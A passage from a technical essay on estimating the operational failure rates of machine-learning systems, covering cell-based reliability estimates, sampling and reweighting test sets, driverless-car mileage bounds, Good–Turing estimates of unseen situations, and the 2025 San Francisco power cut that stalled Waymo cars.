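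The team then estimated each cell's failure rate, λᵢ, by running the model on random points in the cell and counting how often the output differed from the correct label. They took the correct label from the labelled data points in the cell. If those labels conflicted, they assigned the cell the worst possible rate, λᵢ = 1. If the cell contained no data, they treated the model's most frequent output there as the correct label.

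The last step is the weighted sum

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

which is Musa's formula with 62,500 cells in place of operations. Both factors are estimates, so the team also computes a variance,

V[λ] = Σ ( λᵢ² V[Opᵢ] + Opᵢ² V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] V[λᵢ] )

and adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate of λ. This gives an upper bound with 97.5 percent confidence.

The group ran the method on the Siemens example and on two other artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense:

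| Data set | Cells | Error on the test set | Plain average of λᵢ | Estimated λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens example | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

The plain average treats all cells as equally common, much as Musa's testers treated equivalence classes. In the Siemens example, weighting the cells by use raises the average by 64 percent, because the model makes most of its mistakes where the two classes meet, near the middle of the square, and the data are also densest there. For the sparse data, the density is nearly flat, so the weights hardly change the average.

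### Why the estimate is far below the test error

For the Siemens example, the published upper bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. The paper's table also lists a variance of 0.000004, which would mean a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of about 0.0088. The published bound matches the table only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, and the same is true of the other two data sets, up to rounding. The accepted manuscript of the journal article repeats the column heading from 2021, so these "variances" are best read as standard deviations.

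Even on this reading, the bound looks too tight, because the variance formula treats the errors in different cells as independent. A bump with a bandwidth of 0.2 is 50 cells wide, so one stray data point raises the estimated probability of thousands of neighbouring cells together. If the errors in Opᵢ were identical within blocks of 50 × 50 cells, their contribution to the standard deviation could be up to 50 times larger, and the bound could be as high as 0.0053. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice, but they assumed it to keep the mathematics manageable and consider the result a useful first approximation.

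The test error of 0.0180 is more puzzling, because it is 3.7 times the estimated λ. If the test points are random draws from operation, the share that the model gets wrong is also an unbiased estimate of λ, so the method and the test set give very different estimates of the same quantity. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell failure rates to the model's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the output. They see their estimate of λ as a middle point between the plain average and the test error.

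A less favorable explanation is that the method can underestimate failure rates in empty cells. A sample of 10,000 points, for example, could occupy at most 16 percent of the 62,500 cells. In every other cell, the method would treat the model's most common output as correct. Suppose the model is wrong on a share u of the points in an empty cell. If u is below one half, the majority output is right and the method correctly finds a failure rate of λᵢ = u. If u is above one half, the majority output is wrong and the method finds 1 − u. A cell where the model is wrong 90 percent of the time therefore gets a failure rate of 10 percent, and a cell where it is always wrong gets a failure rate of zero.

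The gaps between the test error and the estimated λ in the table fit this explanation. The test error is almost ten times the estimated λ for the sparse data, where more cells should be empty, but only 1.5 times for the dense data. This isn't proof, because the three data sets also differ in other ways. The wide bandwidth may also contribute to the gaps, since it moves probability away from the crowded middle of the square, where the mistakes are.

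Zhao and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every input is perfectly robust but unreliable, so their method compares outputs with the correct label. But in an empty cell, the "dog" classifier would still score perfectly. They argue that a fairly good model rarely makes mistakes in any given cell, but acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model does worse than random guessing in some regions. They suggest finding those regions and paying people to label inputs there, but don't yet have a way to find them.

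### Whether the data represent use

The method estimates Op(x) from whatever data the team has, so those data have to be collected in operation. Training data usually aren't, because developers collect similar numbers of examples from each class so that the model performs well on all of them. An eye-screening set that is half diseased and half healthy would make the method greatly overestimate how often diseased eyes occur.

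Zhao and colleagues reply that a team can estimate the density from a separate set of operational inputs, which need no labels. The team could take them from an earlier product or a simulation, or scale existing data using expert judgement. This answers part of the objection, since unlabelled photographs are much cheaper than labelled ones. But a simulation contains only the lighting and cataracts that somebody programmed into it, and photographs from an earlier product omit whatever that product didn't capture.

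The size of the cells also depends on the data. The separation is estimated from the closest known points of different classes, so adding points can only reduce the estimate or leave it unchanged. The dense data set had a separation of 0.002001, about half that of the Siemens example, so it needed four times as many cells. Zhao and colleagues recommend monitoring the separation as labels arrive and dividing the space again whenever the estimate changes much.

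They also doubt that anyone has an equally rigorous method with weaker assumptions. They may be right about methods that try to assign a failure rate to every part of the input space. But a team that only wants an overall error rate can estimate it from a random sample of labelled inputs, without assuming anything about cells.

### From two dimensions to images

A 256 × 256-pixel image with three colour values per pixel consists of 196,608 numbers, so it is one point in a space of 196,608 dimensions. Dividing each dimension in half would produce 2^196,608 cells, a number with more than 59,000 digits.

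The underwater robot has to recognise six objects in a simulated tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021), an earlier version of Dong and colleagues' paper, uses a variational autoencoder to reduce each of the robot's images to 8 numbers. A variational autoencoder is a pair of learned networks. One compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds an image from the list.

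Kernel density estimation needs some way to reduce the number of dimensions, because its mean squared error shrinks at best in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 8 times as much in eight. In 196,608 dimensions, the factor has more than 14,000 digits.

Dong and colleagues fit the density to the compressed data. They then decode compressed points back into images and surround each image with a "ball" of slightly altered versions. They can afford to test only k of these balls, so they pick k at random and estimate

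λ ≈ Σ wᵢ λᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where λᵢ is the share of altered versions in ball i that the model gets wrong and wᵢ is the estimated density at its centre. The uncertainty they report covers only the choice of balls. They assume that errors in the densities and in the individual failure rates are negligible by comparison.

Zhao and colleagues' earlier version instead tested the 170,000 most common cells for MNIST (handwritten digits) and the 23,000 most common for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). At 6.74 seconds per cell, testing the CIFAR10 cells alone would take about 43 hours if done one after another. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing until the cells cover, say, 99 percent of use, then assuming that the model always fails in the rest. This assumption is safely pessimistic, but it means the estimated probability of failure can never fall below 0.01.

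The argument for compression is that an image's features determine its label, while most individual pixels don't matter. This is reasonable for an oil barrel that fills much of the picture, but riskier for a small lesion in a photograph of the eye. A lesion of 10 × 10 pixels takes up 0.15 percent of a 256 × 256 image, so an autoencoder can leave it out and still rebuild the image almost perfectly. Images of a diseased eye and a healthy one could then have the same 8 numbers and the same estimated density, and the decoded image could show no lesion.

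The method also assumes that every altered version of an input within a cell is equally likely. This hardly matters in the two-dimensional example, because the cells are tiny. For images, it means assuming that the camera produces each of these variations equally often. For MNIST, Dong and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Uniform random changes of that size look like heavy static, whereas a dim room or a shaky hand changes many pixels together in a regular pattern.

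This assumption may have a large effect on the estimates. In the 2021 experiments, the estimated λ was 0.037 for MNIST, where the test error was 0.024, and 0.234 for CIFAR10, where the test error was 0.085. The estimates are higher than the test errors because the method also counts mistakes on altered images. If the camera never produces such alterations, 0.234 is far too high as a forecast. Zhao and colleagues expect small differences within a cell to be mostly noise, but they agree that the distribution should reflect natural variation, such as changes in lighting, and that a safety case has to justify that choice of distribution.

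### Looking for mistakes that users will meet

A density also helps in deciding which mistakes to fix. Researchers who test image models often search for adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a model change its answer. Many of these would almost never occur in use. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines operational adversarial examples as those with a relatively high chance of occurring in operation. This is stricter than requiring examples to be realistic, since a realistic photograph can still be very rare. The paper draws on Adams's data about very rare faults in conventional software.

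The paper proposes learning the density, building an operational data set from it, and then picking starting images that are common and likely to lead to mistakes. A search program would alter each image in natural-looking ways until the model got it wrong. The developers would retrain the model on these altered images, estimate λ again, and repeat the process until λ was low enough. The paper reports no results for this design.

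Zhao and colleagues limit the plan to accidents because a probability distribution can't easily predict what an attacker will do. The stopping rule also relies on the group's preliminary method for estimating λ, so it has the same problem with empty cells. If the model is always wrong in a region, the search would find no disagreement there, and the loop could end without addressing that region.

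### Labelling a sample from the log

A company that already runs its model can avoid estimating a density. Every input in its log is a draw from Op(x), so a random sample of the log contains each kind of input in about the right proportion, and someone only has to label the sample.

*DeepSample* (2024) states the problem generally: given a log of N unlabeled inputs, the tester chooses a much smaller number, n, for people to label. Let zᵢ be 1 if the model gets input i wrong and 0 otherwise. The failure probability over the whole log is θ = (1/N) Σ zᵢ, and the accuracy is 1 − θ. In a simple random sample, the share of mistakes is an unbiased estimate of θ. For models that predict a number instead of a class, the mean squared error replaces θ.

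The expensive part is the test oracle. If a simple program could recognise retinopathy, nobody would need a learned model for it, so an eye specialist has to look at each photograph. Measuring an error rate of about 2 percent to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,000 labels.

Only about 60 of these photographs would show the model making a mistake, so the specialist would spend nearly all the time confirming correct answers. With a more accurate model, even less of the time would go to finding mistakes. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) gives this as the reason for looking beyond representative samples.

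Specialists also make mistakes. Suppose they mislabel a random 1 percent of photographs in a task with two possible labels. A model with a true error rate of 2 percent will appear to have a rate of 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.96 percent. For a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, the apparent rate is 1.1 percent, eleven times too high. Collecting more labels of the same quality would reduce the random variation in these estimates but not the bias.

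One way to need fewer labels is to divide the log into groups with different error rates and take the right share from each. Zenan Li, Xiaoxing Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, base their approach on this principle, which statisticians call conditioning. The variance of z splits into two parts:

Var(z) = E[Var(z | group)] + Var(E[z | group])

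The last term comes from differences between groups. A simple random sample might contain too many images from a hard group, and sampling each group in proportion to its size removes this source of error. The team describes each input using the numbers in the model's last hidden layer, the stage just before its output, instead of defining groups by hand. An algorithm then uses these descriptions to choose which inputs to label, by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions.

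At the invented clinic B, 40 percent of images are dim and much harder for the model. Sampling clear and dim images in proportion to their frequency reduces the variance from 0.0835 to 0.0758, which saves only 9 percent of the labels. Much larger savings require groups that predict mistakes better. Clustering on the last hidden layer may or may not produce such groups, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues got mixed results from clustering.

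Another option is to sample more heavily from inputs the model is likely to get wrong, then correct the accuracy estimate for the uneven sampling. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents a method called DeepEST that does this, using information such as signs that the model may have misclassified an input. With a small set of labels, DeepEST is meant to estimate accuracy in use, which adversarial testing doesn't do, while still finding many mistakes to learn from, where representative testing finds few.

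The textbook way to correct for unequal sampling is to divide by the chance of selection. If each draw picks input i with probability pᵢ, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/nN) Σ zᵢ / pᵢ

with the sum over the n inputs drawn. An input with ten times the usual chance of selection counts one tenth as much. On average, pᵢ in the sampling cancels pᵢ in the formula, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every input that the model gets wrong has some chance of selection.

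Suppose a warning sign flags 5 percent of the images, the model gets half of those wrong, and its overall error rate is 2.9 percent. With the best split of labels between flagged and unflagged images, estimating the error rate then takes about 73 percent fewer labels than a simple random sample for the same precision.

Sampling risky-looking inputs more often is least reliable when mistakes have no warning sign. Suppose a model is confidently wrong on 1 percent of its inputs, and the tester samples these at a tenth of the average rate because they look safe. A sample of 500 labels will contain 0.5 such inputs on average. About 61 percent of the time it will contain none, and the estimated error rate will be one percentage point too low. Each one that does appear adds two percentage points to the estimate. The method is still unbiased over many repetitions, but a company usually runs it once.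 A sensible precaution is to set aside part of the labelling budget for a simple random sample.

*DeepSample* notes that the company can also use the labels to improve the model, by adding them to the training data for the next release. Those labels then can't fairly measure that release, because the new model was trained on them, so the company has to pay for new labels each time.

For a deployed model, I(x) is much easier to learn from a labelled sample than from the model's agreement with itself, so sampling seems better whenever a log and a competent labeller are available. The cell method's main advantage is that it replaces most of the labelling with computing time, which matters if the target is as strict as Fone Follower's and somebody would otherwise have to check all 30,000 answers.

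### Reweighting an unrepresentative test set

Before a launch there is no log, but there may be a labelled test set from somewhere else. If Q(x) is the density of inputs in the test set, the integral for λ can be written as

λ = ∫ I(x) [Op(x) / Q(x)] Q(x) dx

so each test input should count with weight w(x) = Op(x) / Q(x). An input that is eight times as common in use as in the test set counts eight times. The estimate is Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and the Windows team did something similar when it resampled pre-release machines.

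Suppose clinic A has a labelled test set of 1,000 photographs, and clinic B wants to know how the model would do there. The set contains 950 clear images with 19 mistakes and 50 dim images with 10 mistakes. Clear images make up 95 percent of the set but 60 percent of use at B, so each gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. Each dim image gets 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. The weighted error rate is (19 × 0.63 + 10 × 8) / 1,000 = 9.2 percent, which is the true figure for B. (This again assumes that dim images are equally hard at both clinics.)

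The price is precision. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which equals n when all weights are the same and falls as they become more unequal. Here it is 1,000² / 3,579, or about 279. Reweighting has turned 1,000 labelled photographs into the rough equivalent of 279 from clinic B. Even this is generous, because the 50 heavily weighted images are also the ones where the model's results vary most. Taking that into account, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, which clinic B could match with a simple random sample of about 160 of its own photographs.

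The ratio Op/Q also shows a likely flaw in the cell method for images. Dong and colleagues pick their balls at random from the data points and weight them by Op(x). If the data come from operation, as the method assumes, then Q equals Op and every weight should be 1. Common images already appear more often in the sample, so weighting them by density counts their frequency twice. In clinic A, 5 percent of images are dim. If clear and dim images take up equal space after compression, double counting would give an error rate of about 2.05 percent instead of 2.9 percent. Weighting by Op alone is correct only if the data points are spread evenly over the compressed space.

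A team has to estimate the weights, and dividing one estimated density by another works badly where Q is small, because a slight error in the denominator can double a weight. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from operational ones, which needs no medical labels. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives probability c that an input comes from operation, the weight is c / (1 − c). But if clinic B uses a different camera that leaves a detectable trace in every photograph, the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly. It then gives c = 0 for every test image, so every weight is zero and the weights are unusable.

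Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of input that is missing from the test set. Suppose clinic A darkens its room enough that all 1,000 of its photographs are clear, and the model makes 20 mistakes on them. At clinic B, 40 percent of photographs are still dim. Every clear image gets the same weight, 0.6, so the weighted error rate is 2 percent, while the true rate at B is 9.2 percent. The effective sample size is still 1,000, the maximum possible, because the formula measures only how unequal the weights are.

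The average weight should be 1, but here it is 0.6, which means that the test set doesn't cover 40 percent of use. Dividing by Σw hides this gap, as does any method that estimates densities only up to a constant. If the team keeps the weights as they are, the clear images contribute 0.6 × 2% = 1.2 percent to λ. The dim images could contribute anything from 0 to 40 percent, so the data only show that λ at clinic B is between 1.2 and 41.2 percent. To narrow that range, someone has to take photographs in a dim room and have a specialist label them.

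## Rare, unseen and clustered situations

Clinic B knows about its dim room and can take photographs there. The gaps in a driverless car's records are harder to fill. Fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet can drive for years without one. Some situations have never come up, so nobody knows to look for them. Others affect the whole fleet at once, and then thousands of records describe the same event.

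### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car encounters an overturned tanker on an unlit road once in 50 million miles, and one person dies each time. That alone adds two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the rate for American drivers from all causes. A fleet that test-drives 10 million miles has an 82 percent chance of never encountering this situation, in which case its log would contain no evidence of the danger.

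Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. Their method is the zero-failure bound with a mile in place of a test. If R is the probability that a mile passes without a death and C is the desired confidence, the number of clean miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R, the probability of driving a mile without a death, is 1 − 0.0000000109. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is at least this safe, it would have to drive n = 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, and a car that was exactly as dangerous would have none 5 percent of the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

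This is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for cars that do have failures:

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a run with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
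| Rate 20 percent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the reduction in deaths were only 5 percent, the test would take 215 billion miles.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is more than every figure in the injury and crash columns and nearly the 275 million miles in the first column, which applies only if nobody died. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. By the same method, a fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim after one death,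 and about 578 million after two.

Waymo's results for less extreme outcomes are strong. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, 95 percent fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. The published difference of 55 crashes implies that Waymo had about 3 in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. With 3 crashes over that distance, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate.

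Whether this carries over to deaths depends on whether the same situations cause both. Waymo points out that its cars eliminate speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the crashes that people have, but a reconstruction of human crashes can't include a crash that only a learned model would cause.

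Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive the necessary miles before selling the cars. Waymo has not refuted this, since it accumulated its miles by carrying passengers. Those passengers and other road users shared the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence. Kalra and Paddock expected something like this and recommended pilot studies, with regulations designed to change as results arrived.

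### Very high reliability and the value of prior evidence

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot establish the reliability that society demands of software in, for example, aircraft. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recount in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the required failure rates are so low that demonstrating them would take an infeasible amount of failure-free testing.

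A common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is one per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

Choosing a different statistical method doesn't help much if the tester knows nothing beforehand. Suppose she considers every failure rate equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without a failure. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible, the probability that it survives another s hours is

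t / (t + s)

When s = t, this probability is one half, so after a year without failures she can give only even odds of a second. To be confident of a billion hours without failures, she must already have observed several billion.

But engineers usually know something beforehand, and Zhao, Salako, Strigini and their colleagues propose a way to use that knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the data. If the system then has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of this prior distribution that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to state much less, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the car meets its engineering goal". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to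 the most pessimistic conclusion.

Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the engineering goal and p the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out. If there have been no failures, the most pessimistic prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, where the car is bad enough to break the claim but as hard as possible to catch. Reaching confidence c then takes approximately

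n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

miles. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, so p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The goal ε is a hundred times lower. With 90 percent prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 percent confidence, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With 10 percent prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles.

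In the formula, the required mileage n depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence θ. At θ = 0.5, n is about 273 million, close to the RAND result. At θ = 0.95, n is zero, because she already has the confidence she needs. The 69 million miles only raise her confidence from 90 to 95 percent, so the conclusion depends mainly on the grounds for the initial 90 percent.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. An assessor could then ask how many similar subsystems, verified in the same way, had turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is a reasonable basis for a nuclear plant's shutdown system, but it seems weaker for a car, because the subsystem can only respond to detected hazards, and detection usually relies on a learned model.

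The method also requires more driving after a death than a uniform prior would. After one death, supporting a bound of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3.88 billion miles, even with 90 percent prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. No amount of driving without a death can support a bound below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

Moving to a new city also adds to the miles the car needs. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, and the assessor is 99 percent confident that city B is no more dangerous for it. The car then needs another 19 million miles without a death in city B. If she is only 80 percent confident, it needs 170 million, more than twice what it needed in city A. The number is so large because the method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 20 percent chance that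 city B is more dangerous.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify less driving on real roads. Proponents of Bayesian methods largely agree. One researcher, who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, writes in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference is best seen as a way to state how strong the prior evidence must be, and that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

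### Situations that nobody has recorded

Unlike the tanker, some situations can't be written down in advance. The National Academies use the term "open world" for a setting in which a system will meet things that are new to it, such as a new kind of vehicle or disease. This happens even inside the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is designed to operate. A car that drives only by day and in good weather can still meet a new type of scooter.

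According to the National Academies, a safety-critical system in an open world has to detect when something is new and respond sensibly. A self-driving car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, for instance, can slow down to get a better look. For as long as the system is in use, its developers have to keep collecting examples of new things, retraining the model and perhaps changing how the car behaves around them.

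The first step will sometimes fail because of how models learn. A detector can recognise an object as new only if the model represents it differently from the objects it was trained on, but a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its training classes. A model that tells cars from lorries could use only size and outline. A burning car has the outline of a car, so this model might represent it as an ordinary car, and the detector would miss it. Training on more varied data makes such failures less common, but nobody can guarantee that the data varied in every way that will matter.

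### Estimating the unseen share

A log can be used to estimate the probability of encountering a situation that is missing from it. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 trips into situation types and finds 40 types that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a probability of 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent, that the next trip will involve a type that is not in the log.

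This is because 40 of the 10,000 trips in the log are each the only one of its type. Each would have surprised someone who had seen the other 9,999, so surprises make up 40 in 10,000.

The algebra is just as short. Let type s have probability pₛ. It occurs exactly once in n independent trips with probability n pₛ (1 − pₛ)ⁿ⁻¹. If f₁ is the number of types seen once, then on average

f₁ / n = Σ pₛ (1 − pₛ)ⁿ⁻¹

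The right-hand side is the expected unseen share after n − 1 trips, since (1 − pₛ)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that type s has not appeared in those trips. For a large log, one more trip changes this share very little.

The failure probability on the 0.4 percent of trips that are of unseen types is unknown, and those trips could account for nearly all of the risk. Suppose the system fails on one in 10,000 trips of the familiar types. Its overall failure probability is then between about 0.0001, if it handles every new type, and 0.0041, if it handles none.

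Collecting more data reduces the unseen share, but often slowly. In one heavy-tailed distribution, the j-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/j², and the unseen share falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trips. Cutting that share from 0.4 percent to 0.004 percent would then take 10,000 times as much data, or 100 million trips.

Published applications of Good–Turing to automated driving appear to be scarce, although safety engineers in the field worry about the same long tail. A common approach is to look for triggering events, situations that expose a gap in the design, and fix each one as it turns up. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if these events have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them may be economically infeasible. The car could then seem safe enough on all the available evidence,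 because that evidence would cover only hazards the developers had already found. Counting the triggering events seen only once would be a simple check on this.

### How the answer depends on the types

The 0.4 percent depends on how the company sorts its trips as well as on the roads. If it records only the weather, in six categories, it will soon have seen each category many times. No category then occurs exactly once, so the estimated unseen share is zero. If it records the exact position of every nearby vehicle, all 10,000 trips fall in different categories, so the estimate is 100 percent.

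*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect on real data. The preprint extends the idea from absent types to types with fewer than τ examples, where the user chooses τ. One of its data sets comes from two people who wore motion sensors during 14 activities, such as walking. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gives 14 types. Adding sensor tilt gives 44, and adding movement intensity gives 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the data falls into types with fewer than τ examples.

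Pal and colleagues divided a different set of sensor data still more finely, and about 95 percent of the recordings belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They got the same 95 percent for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning systems. The match looks more like a coincidence, because they chose how finely to divide the sensor data, and few diagnosis codes will come up five times in only 275 admissions.

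Their figures also differ from Good–Turing estimates in taking each type's share of the sample as its true probability, so a type that never occurred gets a probability of zero. The unseen share, the case τ = 1, would therefore be zero in every data set. The 95 percent describes how thinly the sample is spread over the chosen types, which helps in deciding what data to collect next but doesn't predict how often something new will turn up.

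A developer can always get a reassuringly low unseen share by merging types. Fixing the types before counting prevents the most obvious abuse, but it doesn't settle how fine they should be. For forecasting reliability, the system's failure probability should be roughly the same throughout each type, and the finer categories for eye photographs did not meet this condition. The best a team can do is probably to report the unseen share at several levels of detail and show which types make it rise.

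Good–Turing also assumes that trips are independent, which can hide the events that matter most. Suppose 100 cars drive on each of 100 evenings, and on one evening a storm floods the streets and 60 cars meet high water. The log then has 60 entries for "flooded street", so that type doesn't count as seen once and adds nothing to the estimate, even though all 60 entries came from a single evening.

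Counting evenings instead of trips fixes this. If three types each appear on only one of 100 evenings, the same algebra gives an estimate of 3/100 = 0.03 new types of this kind per evening, or about one a month. Counting trips could give an estimate of zero from the same log.

### When many cars fail for the same reason

Clustering affects the other estimates as well. Kalra and Paddock's formula, like any zero-failure bound, assumes that each mile is independent of the others. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption and describe it as an approximation that may not hold. It fails when a single cause affects many miles at once. When it rains, every car in the city drives in the rain, so a hundred records from that evening add much less information than a hundred records from different evenings.

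Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose the records come in groups of m, each record has variance σ², and any two records in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of a group's total is then

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term is what m independent records would give, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of records that vary together. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of records by it gives the number of independent records that would give the same precision.

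For 100 cars on each of 100 evenings, with a within-evening correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 10,000 records therefore provide about as much information as 326 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be easy to overlook, reduces the effective sample size to about 5,000.

| Cars per evening | Evenings | Records | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
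| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 333 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 651 |

The evidence doubles when the number of evenings doubles, but it barely grows when ten times as many cars drive on the same evenings. Unfortunately, a growing company adds cars much faster than it adds evenings of driving.

The zero-failure bound has the same problem. Ten thousand independent trips without a failure would limit the failure probability to 0.03 percent. But suppose that on some evenings a shared cause makes every car fail. A hundred evenings without a failure show only that such evenings make up less than about 3 percent of the total, so the failure probability from shared causes could be up to 3 percent, a hundred times the bound for independent trips.

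A team can estimate ρ by checking whether failures cluster on particular evenings, but the estimate reflects only the shared causes that occurred during data collection. The correlation estimated from a hundred ordinary evenings might be near zero, and it would not apply to an evening when the electricity fails.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that it affected 130,000 customers at one point. Traffic lights went dark at major intersections, and videos on social media showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

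Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), confirms the delays and explains their cause. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many lights were out at once that the requests spiked and a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

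Waymo's cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, and such lights weren't especially rare. Waymo had a rule for them, and says that the confirmation procedure had worked well during smaller outages. A list of situations would have included "traffic light without power", and test results for it would have been good. But the list would have lacked "a large part of the city without power", which isn't a situation that a single car can meet.

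Suppose, as an invented example, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening 5 arrive each minute, and every car gets an answer almost at once. In a power cut 40 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one won't get an answer for another 30 minutes, even though nothing about the individual intersections has changed.

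This problem is more fundamental than a wrong frequency in the operational profile. In the formula λ = ∫ f(x) q(x) dx, the probability of failure, f(x), depends only on the input x. In a power cut, it also depends on how many other cars have the same input at the same moment. A team that knew the exact frequency of dark traffic lights and the exact failure rate for a car that meets one alone would still get the forecast wrong.

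The power cut also shows a limit of crash statistics. A car that blocks a street appears in Waymo's safety figures only if there is a collision, so the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes can be accurate even if stationary taxis block a fire engine. The simple safety subsystem that Zhao and colleagues give as an example stops the car, which is safe for one car but less safe when a hundred cars do it on the same evening. Crashes usually have more local causes than stalls do, so clustering probably weakens Waymo's crash comparison only slightly.

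Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reports the planned update. The update should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a different shared cause, such as a failure of the mobile network.

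Waiting for such events is a slow way to measure their frequency. Suppose a company operates in five cities for three years without a fleet-wide stall. By the 3/n rule, those 15 city-years exclude only rates above one stall per city every five years, no matter how many cars the company has. The company could learn more by simulating a citywide power cut in which every car requests help at once, provided that real staff answer the requests at their real speed.

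## When the inputs change, and when the system changes them

Every estimate so far describes the period its data came from. A forecast for next year also requires the operational profile to stay the same, which was the last of the five assumptions behind conventional reliability testing. A learned model's profile can change because the world changes or because people and machines react to what the model does.

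### What can change

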